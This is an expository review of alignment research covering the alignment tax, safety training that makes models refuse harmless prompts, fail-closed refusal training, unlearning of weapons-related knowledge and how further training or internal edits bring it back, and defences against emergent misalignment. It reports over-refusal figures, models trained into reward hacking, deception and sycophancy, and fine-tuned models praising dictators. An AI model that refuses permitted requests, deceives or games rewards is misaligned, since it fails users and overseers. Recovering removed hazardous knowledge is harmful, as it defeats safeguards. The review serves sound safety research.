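Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI reported that RLHF had made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, worse than GPT-3 at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage recovered much of the loss, but not all.

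Lin and colleagues later proposed averaging the weights of the model before and after RLHF. If a weight was 0.40 before and 0.50 after, an equal average sets it to 0.45. This can restore some lost ability, but moving too far towards the old weights also undoes the improvement in behaviour.

Recent work focuses on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training can make such models reason less well. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so a fall from 80% to 74% is a tax of six points. The tax is zero if reasoning performance stays the same or rises, even if the model starts refusing harmless requests.

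One proposed remedy, RPSA, carries out safety training with the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen. Like ablation, it depends on finding the right parts of the model, but it protects them instead of removing them. Other remedies change the training data. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports that supervised training on 1,000 examples made reasoning models much safer, and that the improvement carried over to question answering, summarising and other languages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic examples of good AI behaviour to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

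The size of the tax therefore depends on the training method and on which abilities researchers test. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest is a collection of such harmless prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) uses 50 of them to compare several kinds of additional safety training on models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of the 50 prompts that each model answered.

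| Model | Before | RT | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 98 | 26 | 18 | 60 | 70 | 92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 98 | 40 | 64 | 76 | 34 | 88 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 | 100 | 72 | 74 | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 98 | 58 | 86 | 72 | 96 |

RT (augmented refusal training) trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. CAT and LAT train the model to behave well even when its internal vectors are disturbed, and DeepRefusal trains it to keep refusing when part of its refusal mechanism fails. None of these methods is RLHF, but they show how badly safety training can go wrong.

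Four of the five models originally answered at least 94% of the prompts, so safety training doesn't inevitably cause over-refusal. But CAT made Llama3-8B refuse or evade more than four in five harmless requests. Its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, so anyone who ran only those tests would have missed the damage. The damage was mostly confined to requests that resemble harmful ones, since the model still complied with 85% of ordinary instructions.

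### Safeguards with backups

Small internal edits can also weaken the refusals a model learned in training. Coalson and Hong respond by training several independent safeguards, so that the model still refuses harmful requests if one fails. They call this fail-closed alignment, by analogy with systems that deny access when a part breaks.

In each of ten training rounds, the model has to learn to refuse without the refusal mechanisms that the researchers have already found. A KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. After training, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 1.6% of adversarial prompts, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for the other four methods. In Llama3-8B, disabling all the mechanisms the researchers had found barely reduced how often the model refused.

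Average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points in the five models. Ratings of multi-turn conversations fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10 in four models and rose by 0.1 in Qwen2.5-14B.

The increase in over-refusal was larger. Coalson and Hong report that the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, but this figure weights XSTest and ordinary instructions equally. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, with drops of 26 points in Llama2-7B and 24 in Gemma2-9B. Each result is based on only 50 prompts. The training data also included 200 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar kinds of harmless request.

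The same redundancy would be an obstacle to ablation if the behaviour were unwanted, as it was with Jin and colleagues' dispersed watermark.

### Teaching a model when to do something

Unlike ablation, training can teach a model exceptions, but the result depends heavily on the examples. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma2-2B to refuse harmful requests and gave no weight to preserving its answers to harmless ones, it answered only 40.8% of the harmless prompts. Raising that weight from 0 to 2 increased the figure to 94.5%, while the share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful answer rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

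A single training run can also address several behaviours. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that automates safety fine-tuning, and reports that it reduced sycophancy, political bias and failures to refuse disguised harmful requests. But because training can affect many behaviours, a mistake can spread too, as when OpenAI's reward signals made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

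### Ten failures and their fixes

The broadest recent test of training is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, from Anthropic's fellowship programme. (This Chen did not write the opinion-head study.) In the study, AI agents searched for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours include sycophancy, deception, social bias, hallucination and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

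The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research and proposed a method, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. They repeated this for up to 48 hours per failure. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored as follows:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares and is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method cannot score well by correcting only one form of the behaviour.

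The agents mostly chose familiar kinds of training:

- For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself.
- For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.
- For disguised harmful requests, the methods combined safety fine-tuning with an edit to the model's internal refusal direction.
- For concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it worked better.

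The agents' choices don't show that training beats ablation. Chen and colleagues say the agents followed the dominant literature on each failure. Every method also had to return a trained model, which ruled out edits applied only while the model runs.

The best method was tested more widely than the edits in most ablation studies. It improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and it remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every case in simulated conversations, which put the model in new situations over one to five turns.

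The study's appendix reports lower scores on some capability tests after the fixes, so it doesn't fully support the claim in Anthropic's summary that they worked "without degrading capabilities". The best methods left MMLU scores unchanged or higher for eight of the ten failures, but GSM8K fell by 10 points after training against reward hacking and by 5 after training against social bias. IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell in all ten cases. It fell by between 9.5 and 12 points after training against prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), deception, disguised harmful requests, privacy failures and hallucination.

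These losses passed the study's test, which rejected a method only if the confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 questions each for GSM8K and IFEval, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. No single loss was therefore clearly distinguishable from chance. But if training had no real effect on IFEval and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about one time in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because they share the same questions and several failures use the same base model, but the consistent drop suggests that training does lower IFEval scores.

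Two of Jin and colleagues' removals lowered scores on the same benchmark by 3 and 15 points. The studies used different models, behaviours and versions of the test, so we can't tell from these figures which method is more specific.

Chen and colleagues also trained against all ten failures together. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score in the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any dataset that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. They haven't tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

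## Whether removed knowledge comes back

After preference training, a model may still have the neurons that produce insults, but users may never notice as long as it stays polite. Removing hazardous knowledge has to meet a stricter standard. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon after a little further training, the removal has failed, however harmless its answers were before. Research on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose specified knowledge, therefore has to check whether the removed knowledge returns, as well as measure the damage to related knowledge.

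### Close neighbours and false success

Hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. As Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, vaccine developers need the same virology that could help someone make a pathogen.

Suppression, which hides knowledge, is also easy to mistake for removal, which erases it. Most of the studies below use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the test contains about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, but a model that always answers "A" would score about the same.

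In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a small Gemma model after unlearning with RMU, the training method that Li, Pan and colleagues published with the benchmark. The model chose "A" on 62% of the questions, up from 25% before unlearning. Its low score may therefore be partly due to a disruption in how it answers rather than lost knowledge.

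### Pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ablate neurons that are more active for the unwanted ability than for everything else:

1. They run the model on a forget set, which shows the unwanted ability, and a retain set of other text. For each neuron, they record the average size of its output on each set.
2. They divide the forget average by the retain average to get the neuron's score.
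3. They set the top-scoring 2% of neurons to zero, recalculate the scores and repeat.

A neuron whose activation averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores 6, the ratio of the two. One that averages 3.0 and 2.5 scores only 1.2, so the method removes the less active neuron first. Recalculating the scores after each round helps the method find backup neurons that become active only after earlier removals.

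Their main test removed programming ability, not hazardous knowledge. In the largest model they tested from Meta's OPT family, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on other text by 20%. When they limited the drop in accuracy on other text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating programming from general text, so closely related abilities seem to share more neurons.

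Removing toxic text with the same method harmed general performance much less. In Llama 2 7B, the share of toxic completions fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. In GPT-2 Large, pruning reduced the share from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.5. In an earlier study, task arithmetic reduced it from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. These tests measure how often a model writes toxic text, whereas the programming test measures how well it can predict code, so the results don't show that toxic knowledge is easier to erase.

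The results also depend on how the model was trained. In OPT-1.3B, which was trained with dropout, pruning feed-forward neurons could lower accuracy on code by 59.6 points more than accuracy on other text. The largest difference in Pythia-1.4B, which was trained without dropout, was 46.2 points. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread each ability over more neurons.

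They suggest that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they didn't retrain the pruned models to check, because of the cost. A gentler method in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) shifts neurons' inputs towards their usual range on the retained skill instead of setting the neurons to zero.

### Suppressing SAE features

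Farrell and colleagues suppressed SAE features in four steps:

1. They run the model on papers related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia text, and count how often each feature is active.
2. They discard features that are active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia text.
3. They rank the rest by how often they are active on the bioweapons papers and keep the top 10 to 50.
4. Whenever one of these features becomes active, they set it to a fixed negative value.

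Step 4 goes beyond ablation, which did not work on its own. One test used a feature related to evolution and natural selection, and a question that the model answered correctly with more than 99% probability. Setting the feature to zero changed almost nothing, possibly because other features carry the same information. Setting it to about −20 made the model equally confident in a wrong answer.

Applied to several features at once, the method could lower WMDP scores as much as RMU did, but it reduced performance more than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions. It seemed to reduce performance less than RMU on web text.

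In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) improved the method by first checking whether a prompt concerns the hazardous subject. They chose features that were much more active on hazardous texts than on ordinary ones, then calculated the share of tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt that activated at least one of them. They set all the chosen features to a negative value throughout the prompt only if this share was higher than in 95% of ordinary texts.

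The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, so the original scores 100% by definition. For each method, it used the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept MMLU accuracy at 99% or more, so the loss of MMLU accuracy is nearly the same across methods. MT-Bench rates open-ended answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects | MT-Bench |
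|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| SAE features, always suppressed | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| SAE features, suppressed when relevant | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The conditional version reduced accuracy on the removed subject to nearly the level of guessing, with no measurable loss in the quality of open-ended answers. Its advantage over the original SAE method comes mostly from the check, which prevents it from altering how the model processes texts on other subjects.

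### Redirecting the model's internal state

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model so that hazardous texts produce a useless internal state. Developers choose one layer and a random direction u, then minimise

|h(hazardous text) − c·u|² + α · |h(ordinary text) − h_original(ordinary text)|²

Here h is the internal vector at the chosen layer, c sets how far to push it, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. Training changes the weights of only a few layers. Later layers receive much the same meaningless vector for every hazardous text, but the objective does not require removing the knowledge stored in their weights.

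Farrell and colleagues report that in 2024 Arditi and Chughtai edited a model's internals, without retraining it, and recovered a significant part of the knowledge that RMU had removed. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and adding a large vector that overwrites the rest of the internal state.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested RMU and eight other training-based methods on three recent open-weight models. The table shows RMU's effect on biology knowledge and two general tests, in per cent. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a text.

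| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 → 44.1 | 82.4 → 82.4 | 85.6 → 85.4 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 37.4 | 85.0 → 84.3 | 85.8 → 85.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 → 29.2 | 74.3 → 70.0 | 85.6 → 78.6 |

RMU was among the best of the nine methods. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP score to 25.0%, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 28.1%. Gradient difference, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well, caused damage that MMLU alone would not have revealed. When Jin, Ma and colleagues used it to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, MMLU fell by less than 4 points, but GSM8K fell from 85.8% to zero.

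### Damage to neighbouring subjects

None of these studies compares pruning, SAE features and RMU on the same neighbouring subjects. Both SAE studies tested the side effects of removing biology knowledge on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not on biology itself. Human ageing is the closest of the four to biology, and it was the only one on which either SAE method lowered the model's score, though only by a few questions. When Muhamed and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge, they replaced computer science with biology in the side-effect tests.

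A different test from Muhamed and colleagues comes closer. They trained Gemma on a set of BBC articles, then tried to remove the knowledge in some of them and keep what the model had learned from the others. The conditional SAE method reduced the score for the unwanted articles from 29.5 to 0.4 and the score for the others only from 26.8 to 25.7. Gradient difference reduced the unwanted articles' score almost as far, to 0.7, but the score for the others fell to 7.8. RMU preserved knowledge of the other articles slightly better than the SAE method but only reduced the score for the unwanted ones to 26.6. The model had learned these facts in a short final round of training, so knowledge from its original training may be harder to separate.

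Jin, Ma and colleagues measured RMU's effect on neighbouring subjects directly. Ten of MMLU's subjects concern biology or health, and they make up 15% of its questions. In Intern-S2, one version of RMU lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, but the model still answered 85.8% of the questions in these ten subjects correctly. Its overall MMLU score fell by only half a point, so it can't have lost much in these subjects. Gemma 4 scored 60.4% on the same ten subjects after RMU, and other figures in the paper imply a loss of at least 20 points.

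On current evidence, conditional suppression of SAE features does the least damage to neighbouring knowledge for a given amount of forgetting. The damage from RMU depends heavily on the model, and pruning has the weakest record, since tests on code found considerable overlap. But the SAE method protects other knowledge partly because it removes nothing from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the suppression.

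### How much knowledge returns

A relearning test trains the edited model further and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. If the training includes the facts in the test, a good score may only mean that the model has relearned them. Deeb and Roger (2024) dealt with this by training unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that the held-out facts came back in their tests. If the training can't have taught these facts, the model must still have contained them.

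Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 held-out questions before unlearning, 30 afterwards, and 70 after training on different facts. It has recovered 40 of the 50 answers it lost, or 80%.

Knowledge can return even when the new training is unrelated to the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, after excluding the life-science sections. The last column shows the share of the lost score that came back, calculated as in the example.

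| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After further training | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 87% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 97% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 44% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 67% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 37% |

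The training raised none of the original models' WMDP scores by more than about one point, so it taught them little about either subject. Most of the recovered biology knowledge was therefore probably still in the unlearned models. A low score right after unlearning didn't predict a lasting effect. Gradient difference lowered Gemma 4's biology score to 28.6%, slightly below RMU's result, but further training raised it to 77.4%, close to the original.

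RMU's suppression of biology knowledge lasted best in Gemma 4, the model in which it did the most damage to neighbouring subjects. In the other two models, RMU hardly affected general knowledge, and nearly all the suppressed knowledge came back. This comparison covers only three models with different RMU settings, but it suggests that low collateral damage can be a sign of shallow suppression. More of the removal lasted with the same study's own method, which moves the knowledge into removable parts of the model (see "Training a model with removal in mind").

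How much removed knowledge returns also depends on the data used in later training. In tests with BLUR, an earlier benchmark, data on a related topic was most likely to bring knowledge back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), similar sentence forms mattered more than a shared topic. An unlearned model that passes a relearning test with one dataset may therefore fail with another.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they trained models on the WMDP biology questions. RMU's effect disappeared quickly. When they kept the SAE suppression active during and after this training, the score stayed near chance until about the seventh pass through the questions, then began to rise. Because the models trained on the test questions, this experiment can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned answers. It also relies on the developer keeping the weights private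 and letting outsiders use the model only through an online service.

### Models that never saw the material

Developers can also leave the hazardous material out of the training data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use data filtering to train separate models with different abilities, which they call the gold standard for controlling who can use which ability.

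Filtered models also provide a reference for relearning tests. *When Forgotten Facts Return* reports that Deeb and Roger saw the lack of a reliable reference as an open problem. If the same training raises an unlearned model's score by 40 points and a filtered model's by 10, only the 30-point difference is evidence of hidden knowledge.

Filtering doesn't remove what a model can infer from other data. Roland and colleagues measure this with a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text equally well. A small model trained without children's stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, compared with 0.99 on a category in its training data. It presumably learned much of what it needed from the other stories. In tests with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened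 with size on the excluded subjects and stayed small on the rest.

Roland and colleagues found that ablating modules trained for removal resisted recovery about as well as data filtering did, and substantially better than unlearning after training. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues (not the team behind *A Few Bad Neurons*) as an example of filtering that stayed effective even when outsiders had full access to the weights. However, a filtered model can still learn the subject from new data. Citing the same study, Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery when someone has substantially more data or computing power than their test allowed.

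Filtering also requires developers to find nearly all the relevant documents, and if they miss too many, they have to train the model again. They also have to train a separate model for each combination of allowed subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an argument that a model which has never seen unwanted material may represent it poorly, making the corresponding behaviour harder to control later. This matters more for toxic text, which a model may need to recognise, than for weapons knowledge.

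### A separate goal from alignment?

Siddiqui and colleagues (February 2026) argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They describe alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. Capability control sets hard limits that apply in every context, even when someone tries to get around them. For example, detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal would be off limits whatever reason the user gave.

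On this view, alignment methods are often too weak for capability control. RLHF and edits that change only the model's internal state while it runs suppress unwanted behaviour at best. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend combining controls over the training data, over the model's weights and internal state, and over the surrounding system, for example with filters on its inputs and outputs. They also suspect that capability control causes most of the alignment tax, because developers usually pursue alignment and capability control in the same training. They point to the refusal of harmless requests but haven't tested the idea by separating the two goals.

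This distinction changes the case for ablation, which applies in every context and so suits a rule with no exceptions. Ablation would still have to leave harmless biology knowledge intact and withstand further training, and the methods in this section rarely do both.

One objection is that a large model's knowledge is too diffuse and interconnected to remove a hazardous part without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult but reply that making the knowledge harder to recover is worthwhile, because most people who might misuse a model have limited resources. This is convincing for models available only through a company's service, since users can't freely retrain them. It is less convincing for open-weight models protected by RMU, because ordinary training on other subjects restored between 64% and 97% of the biology score they had lost.

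## Training a model with removal in mind

Most ablation experiments start with a finished model, in which an unwanted behaviour may share components with useful behaviours or have backup components. Developers who control training can try to avoid both problems by blocking unwanted directions while the model learns, or by collecting unwanted material in parts of the network they plan to switch off later.

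### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Much of the work on fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the fine-tuned models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change.

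Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 and tested it on emergent misalignment. Researchers choose several directions that represent unwanted concepts and remove them from the model's internal vectors each time it processes a training example.

A model might learn to write insecure code by becoming reckless in general or by learning something specific to code. If becoming reckless in general depends on the blocked directions, the model has to learn something specific to code instead.

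Nadaf tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-14B:

1. The unmodified model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious.
2. Many such pairs, in four unrelated subjects, gave the main directions that separated the two readings. The directions from different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.
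3. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples and removed these directions throughout the training.

The fine-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time without the removal and 0% of the time with it. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

The timing of the removal mattered. Three edits to the weights after training left the misaligned tendency in place, and in the clearest case about 97% of the removed signal formed again. Removing the directions from the training updates rather than from the internal vectors also had no effect.

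The successful removal had perfect efficacy on this test but poor specificity, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model wants it to learn something. The study covers only one model.

A less successful test appears in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which reports that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's internal vectors in a consistent way. The researchers removed five directions at the middle layer while training three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic documents about topics such as baking cakes, which reduced the shift only modestly. The experiment measured traces of the topic rather than bad conduct, but it shows that blocking a few directions in one layer doesn't always prevent a model from learning what they represent.

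### Penalising features instead of removing them

A gentler approach lets the model use the suspect features but penalises it for strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose SAE features that could both produce misalignment in a normal Llama-3.1-8B and reduce it in a misaligned version. During fine-tuning, they added this penalty for each feature that misalignment strengthens:

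λ · max(0, new activity − original activity)²

If the original activity is 0.5 and the new activity is 0.9, the penalty is 0.16λ. If the new activity is 0.3, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

The method was tested on six kinds of training data, such as incorrect financial advice and code with security flaws. The model was supposed to learn each narrow task without becoming misaligned on other subjects (emergent misalignment), so this was a strict test of whether the method blocks only the unwanted behaviour. At one penalty strength, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

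Longer training brought the misalignment back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had begun to use other features or layers, much as other components can compensate for an ablated one. Here, though, training created or strengthened the alternative mechanism, so a developer would have to keep testing until training ended.

Training for less time may also work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Early stopping eliminated it and kept an average of 93% of task performance. In the paper's medical experiments, however, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. Any internal edit should have to beat this baseline, because early stopping doesn't require finding the right features.

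### Persona vectors before and after the damage

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 study published by Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination or an "evil" manner. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait by taking a difference of averages.

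Developers can suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the finished model generates text. Alternatively, they can use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning but not afterwards.

Developers can help keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by adding the trait's direction to the model's internal vector during training, which is a form of steering rather than ablation. Suppose the vector starts at 0 along that direction and the training examples are easiest to reproduce at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to move the vector from 0 to 3, and the finished model keeps the trait. If the developers add 3 themselves, the weights don't have to change in this direction, and the vector returns to 0 when they stop.

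Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested both uses on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They report that Chen and Arditi, two of the researchers behind persona vectors, recommend the preventative version because it preserves MMLU accuracy.

Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows, in percentages, the trait scores after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering, and the range of MMLU scores across all steering strengths and both traits.

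| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 69.6–70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 58.0–62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 74.7–76.2 |

Varying the steering strength changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points for any one model and trait. Preventative steering therefore preserved general knowledge, but most of the trained trait usually remained, and only Llama's sycophancy fell below 50%.

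Subtracting the vector while the model generated text brought trait scores below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40% at the strongest setting. These results can't be fairly compared with those for preventative steering, though they look much better. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which hardly showed the traits, but added it while training models on examples full of them. They measured MMLU only for preventative steering, so their audit can't show which method reduces general ability less.

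MMLU scores also did not reflect a change in how the models handled harmful requests. Preventative steering against hallucination made all three models much less likely to comply with harmful requests on one benchmark. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Part of this drop probably came from restoring refusals that the hallucination examples had badly weakened. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another benchmark. Each result comes from a single run.

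### The same defence under reinforcement learning

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared preventative steering with simpler defences. One was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and drops this instruction afterwards. Unlike the usual guardrail, the prompt calls for the bad behaviour, so that training doesn't have to build it into the weights.

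Another defence mixed 5% ordinary examples into the training data. The researchers selected examples whose answers had a high probability under an aligned model and a low probability under deliberately misaligned models, then discarded refusals.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. The second is the percentage of misaligned answers to questions on the subject of the training data. It should stay close to its value without a defence, because it shows whether the model could still learn the narrow task.

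| Training data | No defence | Persona vector | Inoculation prompt | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.9 / 53.2 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

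The persona vector reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6%, and the selected examples, which are ordinary training data, reduced it by 94.3%. The persona vector also prevented much of the narrow learning on three of the four datasets, while the selected examples left it intact. However, the persona vector led to fewer incoherent answers.

The persona vector did not harm supervised training on harmless tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had rarely seen, accuracy after training was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty like the one in RLHF on another harmless task, in which the usual arithmetic symbols had new meanings. The penalised model learned almost nothing, while ordinary training reached 30% to 38%.

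Preventative steering failed under reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak persona vector and fell to 38% with a stronger one. Disturbing the model's internal state may have done so much harm because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the correct answers itself, rather than getting them from a dataset as in supervised training. This failure matters because developers often use reinforcement learning to shape assistants, and OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to that stage.

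### Reserving parts for unwanted knowledge

A model already has most of its knowledge before fine-tuning begins, so to keep a subject in separate components from the start, developers have to intervene during pretraining, when the model learns from large collections of text.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to train a model so that part of it can be removed later. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the updates by a mask that depends on the example. Suppose a virology paper would normally change one weight in the main network by 0.04 and one in a reserved part by 0.03. With masks of 0 and 1, the first weight doesn't change and the second changes by 0.03. After training, developers delete the reserved part.

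Cloud and colleagues found that material related to the labelled examples also tends to collect in the reserved part of the model, an effect they call absorption. Without this effect, the method would be of little use, because developers could leave the labelled examples out of the training data instead. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed the updates for the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also became associated with Sacramento, Los Angeles and Oregon, although they had not routed those words.

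Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and a small share of the MLP neurons in each layer, and treated the training data in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved parts.
- Text labelled as ordinary passes through the model with the reserved parts set to zero.
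- Unlabelled text passes through the whole model and can update all of it.

The rule for ordinary text should reduce the harm that Li and Janson measured when they zeroed components in a finished model, because here the rest of the model was trained to work without the reserved parts.

In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

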